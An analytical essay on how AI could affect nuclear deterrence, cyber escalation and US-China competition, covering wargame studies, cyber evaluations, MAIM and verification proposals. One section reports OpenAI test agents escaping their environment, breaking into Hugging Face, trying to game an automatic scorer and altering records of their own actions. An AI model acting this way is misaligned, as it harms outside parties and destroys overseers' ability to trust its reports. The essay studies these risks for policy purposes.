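Jensen and colleagues used a different method and found the models much more restrained. They asked eight models 9,514 multiple-choice questions, five times each. On the questions about a crisis, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using them, whereas the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4 had used tactical nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games.

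The contrast is partly because Payne counts nuclear use per game, and a player has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in each game. If a model had a 2% chance of using one on each of 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games, it would do so in about 28% of games, still well below his figures. The rest of the gap probably arises because threats in his games built up over many turns and one side had to win.

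The models' answers were also unstable. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases some of the five recommended nuclear threats or use while others did not. A model whose advice on nuclear threats changes when the question is repeated is of little use in a crisis. The models recommended nuclear threats or use 31% of the time on average when advising North Korea, but 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real military doctrines.

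These experiments can't show how likely a real nuclear war is. The models were given only a written scenario, and nobody would die if they chose badly. Payne had also assigned them roles, including a leader described as unpredictable, so some of their bravado was role-play. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their questions left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in an earlier wargame, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The experiments are good evidence against assuming that a model will be cautious, and they are a reason to use long simulated crises, as well as single questions, to test any system that military advisers use.

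### How AI could make deterrence safer

AI could also prevent some false alarms by comparing a satellite warning with radar data, weather conditions and earlier false alarms faster than a tired officer could. It would not panic or feel humiliated, though it might imitate people who do. Rendall and colleagues add that it could reduce misunderstandings between governments and help monitor arms control agreements. For example, it could check satellite images for new silos or compare declared missile movements with what inspectors have seen.

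Much of the technology that helps inspectors count missiles could also help an attacker find them. But inspectors can use data that is weeks old, whereas an attacker needs to know where a mobile launcher is now. Governments could therefore agree to share delayed data that would reveal cheating without exposing their launchers.

In the same volume as Fearon's essay, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time may be a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what a rival has, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees because racing encourages developers to neglect safety. Openness would help in either case, but Kreps's argument for speed is less convincing because a faster race would also leave governments less time to protect their weapons and test new warning systems.

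### Arms control without New START

Governments face these risks with less nuclear arms control than they had a few years ago. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Before the treaty expired, Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Trump called for a new treaty instead.

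The end of the treaty makes it much easier for the United States and Russia to counter AI by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles, which they could do far sooner than they could build new submarines. This would help more of their weapons survive an attack, but each side would have to guess how many warheads the other had added.

China is already expanding its nuclear arsenal, and no treaty limits how many warheads it can have. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and just over 600 in 2024, and expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China has also built about 300 new missile silos and is developing the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. A larger arsenal makes a disarming strike against China much harder, and may partly be a response to America's missile defences and increasingly accurate weapons. But launching on warning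 would leave China's leaders only minutes to decide whether an alarm was real.

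## How could cyberattacks start or widen a war?

Missile-warning systems run on computer networks, as do the power grids, banks and hospitals that a country needs in a war. A government that finds a foreign intruder in one of these networks during a crisis may have little time to work out what the intruder intends.

Government hackers mostly spy, commit sabotage, or prepare for sabotage by getting into a system and leaving it undamaged until a war starts. Sabotage is far more provocative than spying, which governments generally tolerate because they all do it. When an interviewer asked President Trump about Chinese hacking in 2025, he answered that the United States does the same to China.

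The victim of a network intrusion often cannot tell spying from preparation for sabotage because both begin the same way. The intruder has to get in, avoid detection, learn how the network works and gain administrator privileges. Someone who can read a power company's files can often delete them too. The intruder may not know how the access will be used, since a government can order its spies to commit sabotage years later.

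Investigators have to infer the purpose of an intrusion from its target. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had got into the networks of energy, water, transport and communications organisations and stayed in some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing for sabotage, partly because the targets made little sense for spying. China denied involvement. The same reasoning would not work for an intrusion into a defence ministry, because an attacker could want either to spy on it or to disable it.

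### Networks that serve nuclear and conventional forces

This confusion is most dangerous in systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) examines how attacks on such systems could start a nuclear war that nobody intended. Entanglement also includes basing nuclear forces alongside conventional ones and using missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, according to a Carnegie Endowment report.

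American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles heading for the United States, but they also help American forces in Europe shoot down conventional ones. Russia might attack the satellites to get its conventional missiles through. "But from our perspective, it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war," Acton says in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*.

Acton calls this danger "misinterpreted warning". He also describes a "damage-limitation window", in which the victim may escalate even if it understands that the attack is part of a conventional war. Without its satellites, it could do little to intercept or destroy the enemy's nuclear missiles if the war turned nuclear, so it may act while it still can. Both dangers exist even when the victim's second-strike capability is secure.

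Hacking could also widen a war by mistake, because the victim may take spying for the start of an attack. Suppose American hackers enter a Chinese command network during a war over Taiwan to learn where conventional missiles are going, and the network also carries nuclear orders. Chinese technicians find the intrusion but can't tell whether the hackers could block those orders. China sends its nuclear missile trucks into the countryside as a precaution, and American analysts see the trucks leave and suspect that China is preparing to fire. Separate networks for nuclear orders would reduce the risk, but they are expensive, and outsiders may not know that the networks are separate.

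This path is more likely to widen a war than to start one, because few governments would risk such an operation in peacetime if they understood what the network did.

### Attacks on power, water and finance

Cyberattacks have killed very few people so far. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment manually. A longer blackout could be much deadlier. In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of people in Texas without power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, many of them from the cold.

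Finance is another target. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite an International Monetary Fund finding that extreme losses from cyber incidents had quadrupled in size since 2017. They also note that Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals attacked its government's computers. An attack that stopped wages and food payments for weeks might kill few people directly but could still cause a national crisis.

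Governments have said they might answer cyberattacks with force. NATO declared in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its mutual defence commitment. The American nuclear strategy of 2018 went further. Under it, the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks, including those on civilian infrastructure or on nuclear command and warning systems. It is hard to know whether a president would do so after a blackout. But a blackout is harder for leaders to keep quiet about than stolen files, and voters may demand retaliation.

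Attackers can also misjudge how much damage an attack will do. In 2017 Russian malware called NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and, by an American government estimate, caused about $10 billion in losses. An operation meant as a limited warning could disable hospitals in countries outside the dispute.

### Blaming the wrong attacker

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible airstrikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq. The hackers turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them. Twenty years later, Russian military hackers attacked the Winter Olympics in South Korea and planted clues in their malware that falsely pointed to North Korea.

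Investigators usually identify hackers by their tools, habits, working hours and past operations. AI could make these clues less useful, because agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) can work at any hour and groups in different countries can use the same model. In a campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025, a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude, an American model, for an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. The model's country of origin did not reveal who was using it. Anthropic could investigate because the hackers used its service, but if hackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody else would have comparable records. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

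Hackers have reportedly already used AI against government networks. *Taiwan Reports AI-Agent Cyberattacks on Government Networks* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes Taiwan's statement that AI agents had helped target its government systems. On 4 December the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool to break into networks used by the CIA and FBI. China's embassy rejected the accusation, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

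Blaming the wrong country for a cyberattack is unlikely to start a war by itself, because a government can wait for better evidence before responding to most attacks. The mistake is more dangerous when leaders already expect an attack from the country they blame, or fear that waiting will let the intruder do more damage.

### How capable AI has become

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a small company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and the institute later tested a newer version. The table combines the institute's results with those Woodward and Rogoyski report for Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model.

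| Model | Attempts completed, out of ten | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 steps |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 22 steps |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | Not given |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 steps |

The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, in separate tests of shorter tasks, the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, that length would grow about sixfold in a year. The newest models exceeded the trend, but the institute does not know whether the trend has accelerated.

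The simulated networks were easy targets because the models started with access to them, nobody was defending them, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The results therefore do not show that a model could break into a well-defended ministry.

OpenAI's findings about GPT-6 Astra are more worrying because they concern well-protected software. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, says that the model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. The company was judging its own product, but it had a commercial reason not to exaggerate a danger that delayed the model's release.

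### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured hacking skill, so OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, but nobody had told them to attack another company. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents that were messaging each other took part.

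An outsider would have found it very hard to guess the agents' motive. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the models had been trying to get the test's answers. METR and Redwood Research, which studied the agents' messages and reasoning, later concluded that the agents could already produce the answers illegitimately and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept their solutions as legitimate. Some agents also altered records of their own actions.

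For about a week, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew who was responsible for the attack, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), saying that it had told the police and did not know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, and discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

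Woodward and Rogoyski object to news reports that the models "went rogue", because this takes attention away from the people who removed the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They have a fair point about blame, but the attack is no easier for a foreign government to interpret, because those people did not intend it either.

If the agents had broken into China's defence ministry instead, the ministry would probably have traced some of the activity to an American company with Pentagon contracts and found that the intruders had tried to hide what they were doing. If China had asked for an explanation on 14 July, American officials and OpenAI could both have honestly denied any knowledge of the attack. A week later, OpenAI would have had to withdraw its denial and say that the agents had been trying to cheat in a test. Chinese intelligence officers might reasonably have thought that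 a spy agency had invented this story.

OpenAI could have tried to prove it by handing over the agents' records, as it did to METR and Redwood. But those records might reveal a lot about its most advanced models and about flaws in American software, and the US government might forbid OpenAI from sharing them with China. The ministry would have to decide how to respond before the evidence arrived. It would probably disconnect its systems and protest rather than attack, unless the intrusion reached nuclear command networks or happened during a confrontation over Taiwan.

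After real accidents, a state that ordered an attack could also blame a runaway agent, and rivals might then be less willing to believe that explanation when it was true. Requiring developers to report such incidents quickly would help. According to an article in Fortune (2026), the public knows about the July attack only because the companies chose to disclose it, and no policy on frontier AI would have required them to tell even a government.

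OpenAI has since tested whether newer models would do something similar. In a simulation based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model may behave differently outside a test.

### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to war

The historical evidence is much less alarming than these scenarios. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness (2014) studied cyber conflict between rival states from 2001 to 2011. They found it in only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals, and most incidents were minor. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov (2019) compared the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in Ukraine in the first years after Russia's 2014 intervention. They found that the cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting and that hackers on both sides had trouble keeping up with it.

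About an hour before Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems that used the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's army relied on. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, a NATO member, but NATO did not respond with force. Russia's missiles and drones later did far more damage to Ukraine's power grid than its hackers had ever done.

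Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), argue that cyber operations are poorly suited to escalation because they take a long time to prepare, may fail when leaders need them, and usually do limited damage. Secrecy also lets both governments avoid a public confrontation. Leaders sometimes choose a cyberattack to avoid using force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off an airstrike and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

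Public opinion may also help keep cyberattacks from escalating. In survey experiments by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019), Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. An exception to this restraint came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

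This is good evidence that ordinary spying and minor sabotage seldom cause wars. It is weaker evidence about attacks that kill hundreds of people or disrupt nuclear command systems, because there have been no confirmed cases of either. States may also be saving their most damaging access for a major war.

### What AI changes, and who gains

AI weakens some of the reasons for restraint in using cyberattacks. If AI agents can prepare a cyberattack in hours, leaders could launch one as an immediate response in a crisis. If attacks become more reliable, generals might plan a war around them. And people who fear escalation cannot restrain an agent whose actions they don't know about.

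The risk also depends on the number of attacks. Suppose one serious intrusion in 10,000 leads to an armed clash. With 100 serious intrusions a year, the chance of at least one clash that year is about 1%, but with 10,000 it is about 63%. This assumes that every intrusion carries the same independent risk, but governments might get used to frequent intrusions and react less strongly to each one. They would also still have other reasons for restraint, above all fear of the losses a war would bring.

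Defenders can use the same models. Rebecca Slayton, whose work Woodward and Rogoyski discuss, argued in 2017 that the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace depends on each side's skills and organisation, so it can differ between pairs of opponents. A bank with a large security team may benefit from AI while a small water company falls further behind.

Giving defenders the strongest models first could therefore help a lot, but the head start is short. The AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight model it tested trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. A company that fixes its systems within three months would finish before attackers could download a similar model, but a hospital that takes a year would be exposed for at least five months.

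Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. OpenAI plans to avoid this problem by giving approved defenders access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities, starting with a small group of testers.

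When American defenders get early access to AI models that find software flaws, rivals may fear that American hackers have it too, because intelligence agencies can exploit the same flaws that companies can fix. Anthropic said that its model Mythos Preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. If American agencies report such flaws quickly, the resulting updates also protect Chinese ministries that use the same software. If the agencies keep some flaws for their own use, China has good reason to fear the head start, and it cannot check which they are doing.

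## What could keep rivals from fighting over advanced AI?

A government that cannot check how its rival is using a lead in AI may prepare for the worst. Researchers have proposed four main ways to keep this from leading to war. States could threaten to sabotage any AI project that goes too far, make sure they could survive coming second, limit what they would do with a lead, or agree on rules and check each other's compliance.

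| Strategy | How it is meant to work | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | States don't try for dominance because rivals would disable the project | Rivals can see the project, damage it and make clear what would provoke them | An attack comes too early or too late, or starts a larger war |
| Resilience | Losing the race is no longer a disaster, so leaders have less reason to fight over it | Defences that work against a more advanced opponent | The leader's advantage is too large to withstand |
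| Restraint | The leading state convinces rivals that it will not use its lead to destroy them | Limits that survive a change of leaders and that rivals can check | Rivals don't believe in the limits, or the leader removes them |
| Agreement | Rivals accept the same rules and inspect each other | Access to data centres and a reliable count of AI chips | A state cheats with hidden chips, or nobody punishes it |

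### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. A state that expected this, the paper argues, would have less reason to start such a project. The paper calls its proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. A saboteur would instead act before the rival's AI was finished.

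For MAIM to work, states have to know roughly what their rivals are building and be able to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that both are possible today. Security at most AI companies is lax enough for a well-resourced state to spy on them, and the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. A great power could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

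States also have to control how far the sabotage goes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that starts with spying and covert interference with training runs, then moves up to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and then to physical strikes. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

Finally, states need to know roughly what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. But companies automate research gradually. A spy might report that AI does 80% of the work at one laboratory and 95% at another, and leaders would have to decide whether either was close enough to the line to justify an attack.

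Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work with vague red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring nuclear retaliation, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that vague threats deter attacks, because rivals have other reasons not to attack the grid. A government might also cross a red line on AI research without realising it, whereas it would know that it was attacking a power grid.

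The critic David Abecassis thinks the step from automated research to superintelligence could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, they would move the red line earlier. This would give rivals more time, but the rivals would be threatening projects that are less clearly dangerous.

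### Would the threat deter anyone?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. They argue, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails.

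More destructive sabotage is a better deterrent, but it is also more likely to start a war. Suppose a state expects a finished project to be worth 100 and to cost 10. If sabotage would only stop the project, the state should go ahead unless the chance of successful sabotage is more than 90%. If successful sabotage would also do 200 worth of other damage, a 30% chance would be enough to deter the state.

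Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state that continued its project. The state would have to spend money protecting the project, which would slow it down. If it ignored repeated warnings and minor attacks, its rivals would also learn that its intentions were hostile. The first point is convincing, but the second is less so, because a company has good reasons to protect its data centres from thieves and terrorists, and a rival could easily mistake this ordinary security for preparations to dominate the world.

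Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also object that sabotage is less reliable than nuclear retaliation and harder to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on tracing attacks, since a state that expects its project to fail has less reason to pursue it, whoever the saboteur is. They are right about deterrence, but the victim's response will depend on whom it blames. If Russia sabotaged an American training run and the United States blamed China, MAIM could lead to a war between two countries that had not sabotaged each other's projects.

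Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that either leading country could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one. They may be right, but if they are wrong, states that followed their advice could attack each other over an advantage that neither was about to get.

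The RAND researchers worry about this kind of premature attack, based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that it could happen but blame the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack with or without MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. This defence is fair, but they also want governments to accept sabotage more readily as self-defence, and a government that already considers sabotage legitimate will probably need less evidence before ordering it.

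*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models how sabotage could become routine. In its simplest version, the United States and China's combined growth would be highest if they cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. For example, suppose each gets 10 if neither sabotages and 5 if both do. If only one does, it gets 12 and its victim gets 2. Both will choose sabotage and end up with 5 each.

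The competition in Root's model gets worse when the model includes powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike. But adding risks that threaten both countries, such as terrorists misusing AI or developers losing control of it, could make cooperation possible. If sabotage in the example also raised the risk of a shared disaster enough to lower the saboteur's payoff by 4, each side would do better to refrain, whatever the other did. Cooperation therefore depends partly on whether leaders take these shared risks seriously.

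### Surviving second place

A state has less reason to attack if it can live with losing the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to "ride out" the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not a plan to win the race or slow it down. It draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

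In the earlier bargaining example, a state facing a very destructive war attacked only if it expected to be subjugated. Resilience is meant to ensure that a state that loses the race loses bargaining power but still survives.

A planning exercise gives some support for this reasoning, though its participants were not leaders in a real crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes how they debated what the United States should do if China reached AGI first. The size of the advantage they expected China to gain affected how seriously they considered responses that might help American AI development but make a crisis more dangerous. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage would last.

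Coming second might even be an opportunity. Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), compares the competition over AI to five races, only one of which is the sprint to the most advanced systems. If accidents with AI become common, a country that handles them well could gain more from the technology than the country that built it first. This seems plausible for economic competition, but it would do little to reassure a country whose rival had already gained a decisive military advantage.

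Many resilience measures would be useful even if nobody ever built AGI. For example, hospitals benefit from being able to keep working during a cyberattack, and that ability threatens nobody.

Protecting data centres is more controversial. MAIM relies on AI projects remaining vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting them so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller want AI infrastructure to be harder to disrupt. A government could protect its hospitals and banks under either strategy, but it would have to choose between the strategies for its largest data centres.

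American resilience would also do little to reassure China. It would make the United States less likely to attack if China was catching up, but China would still fear what the United States might do with a lead. Some preparations could make that fear worse, as missile defence already does. The strategy could make war less likely on both sides only if China was also confident that it could survive coming second, and if the United States left China's nuclear deterrent intact.

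*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance as an alternative to threats of preventive attack.

### Restraint by the leader

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made it easy to do so. But an aggressive government would make the same promises, and might even spend more to back them up, because it has more to gain from avoiding a war until it is strong enough to dominate everyone. Spending money to show good intentions is therefore poor evidence of them.

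A promise is more believable if whoever makes it can't break it or would be harmed by breaking it. The table lists some of the measures Patell and Guest discuss and how well a rival could verify them.

| Measure | What a rival could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | What American officials say over several years | Whether they mean it |
| Appointing officials known for restraint | Their careers and public statements | How they or their successors would use overwhelming power |
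| Giving Congress more control over the use of force | The text of the law and how presidents apply it in public | Whether it would stop a secret operation |
| Training AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty | The published instructions for the systems | Whether the military has a version without them |
| Keeping many AI chips in a country the United States does not control | How many chips are there and who guards them | How many chips the United States has elsewhere |

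Laws are the easiest of these to verify, but they have gaps. A bill proposed in 2014 would have required presidents to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Presidents can also withhold information about covert operations from most of Congress. Patell and Guest suggest closing some of these gaps, but a rival would still have to rely on Congress to resist a president whose attack looked likely to succeed.

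Limits written into AI systems are much harder for a rival to verify. Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and the US government could ask them to include respect for other countries' sovereignty. But models do not always follow these documents, and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the training that makes a model refuse a request. A rival would need to know that every powerful American system had the limits, that nobody had removed them, and that there were no secret systems.

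Even a model that always obeyed its limits could help someone get around them. It might refuse to design a weapon but invent a new material that makes the weapon possible, or help build a successor that has no limits. A model that passed its limits on to every later generation would prevent such a successor, but the people in charge could then find mistakes very hard to correct. They could also use the same technique to make malicious rules permanent.

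Special chips could in principle stop AI systems from acquiring certain dangerous capabilities, and rivals could physically inspect the chips. But the chips might take several more years to develop, and they would not prevent useful research from leading to new weapons.

Keeping American chips abroad could be the most convincing measure, because a rival would not have to trust American officials. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The United States might try to seize the chips first, though it would then have to attack in two places at once. The main problem is how many chips to send. The United States could soon do without a small number, and few presidents would agree to send most of the country's chips abroad.

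Some signals of restraint could also cause the alarm they are meant to prevent. If the Pentagon announced strict new rules for weapons invented by AI, China might conclude that the Pentagon was about to build some. Less dramatic measures, such as stronger laws and regular talks, could be enough to reassure a rival that already doubts the danger.

### What inspectors would have to check

If the United States and China both accepted limits on AI, neither would have to rely on the other's restraint alone. But they would need a way to detect cheating. The most practical way is probably to monitor the computer chips used to train the largest models, because these are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

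In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how models are trained. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, then rerun small parts of the training to check that the record matched the snapshots.

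The sample could be quite small. Suppose a country has declared a million AI chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. Inspectors who chose 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of those 10,000.

Inspectors would have no chance of finding a training run that used chips a country had never declared. They would therefore need to track chips from the factory onwards and account for those sold or smuggled before the agreement began.

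Hendrycks and Khoja suggest location verification, a way to check roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This would help inspectors notice if a chip left the country where it was supposed to be or stopped replying.

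The limit on training would also have to fall as algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a developer could reach it after two years with a ninth of the original amount. The limit would not stop a state from running more copies of a model it already had, so inspectors might also have to check how the chips were used after training.

Governments would worry that inspectors might steal their secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having AI systems do part of the inspection and report only whether a data centre was breaking the rules. But each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspecting system. Patell and Guest call much of the technology for verifying AI systems relatively immature, while Hendrycks and Khoja find the early research promising.

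NIPP, an American defence policy institute, argues that arms control is the wrong model for AI because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. This is a strong objection to a ban on "military AI", since people can use the same model to plan a factory or a battle. It is weaker against limits on very large training runs, because inspectors can count the chips without knowing what the model is for. NIPP also argues that China would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it caught up. That may well be right, but a state that is behind has little reason to sign an agreement that makes its disadvantage permanent.

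### The American and Chinese talks

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Switzerland in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* reports that both governments included the agreement in their accounts of the meeting.

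The talks expanded in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. The White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, whose next meeting was due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House did not explain what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments confirmed the incident channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China later called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

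In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the governments also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he expected the two sides to advance the dialogue when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month. It is unclear whether they have held a formal session of the dialogue since.

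The incident channel would be useful if one country's AI agents broke into the other's networks, but officials could only use it to share what they knew. Even OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack until about a week afterwards. Sharing test results would be harder but might do more good, because it could reveal such behaviour before a company gave its agents access to the internet.

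Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" that day.

China's account was vaguer. Its state news agency, Xinhua, said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent had described, so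 each government can decide for itself what it agreed to.

The agreement, as Bessent described it, also does not specify how much a human has to do. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or must confirm each strike. A commander with ten seconds to accept a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may not be making it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machines under wartime pressure. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

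A rule requiring human involvement could still prevent some accidents, and leaders might agree on its details more easily now that both have accepted the general idea. But the rule would not stop the preventive wars that MAIM, resilience and restraint are meant to avoid, because human leaders would order those wars.

The talks have not slowed the race either. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said on CNBC that the United States must stay ahead.

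### Who would enforce an agreement?

An agreement on AI would need somebody to act when inspectors found a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot force the country to stop. Each great power can veto Council action against itself, a problem Baruch tried to solve in 1946.

A body that could stop a great power from building superintelligence would need far more power, such as the ability to shut down AI chips in any country. It might also want the most advanced AI for itself, to find hidden projects and keep pace with anyone who cheated. It would then have the monopoly that the agreement was meant to prevent. If the body's leaders abused their position, or one government took control of it, no rival state could resist. Hendrycks and colleagues reject both a worldwide moratorium and a monopoly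 as strategies for superintelligence.

Such a body is also politically unlikely. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and China probably wouldn't let foreigners switch off its data centres.

Governments could make an international body less dangerous by dividing its powers. The body could inspect data centres without owning any advanced AI, and several rival states could each hold part of the code needed to shut down chips. But if a shutdown required the consent of both the United States and China, either could block its own punishment. Without that veto, each would have to accept that the other and its allies might shut down its economy.

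MAIM needs no central authority because it leaves enforcement to the rival states, which could sabotage any project that broke the rules. This keeps power divided, but a state could still attack because it misjudged what its rival was building.

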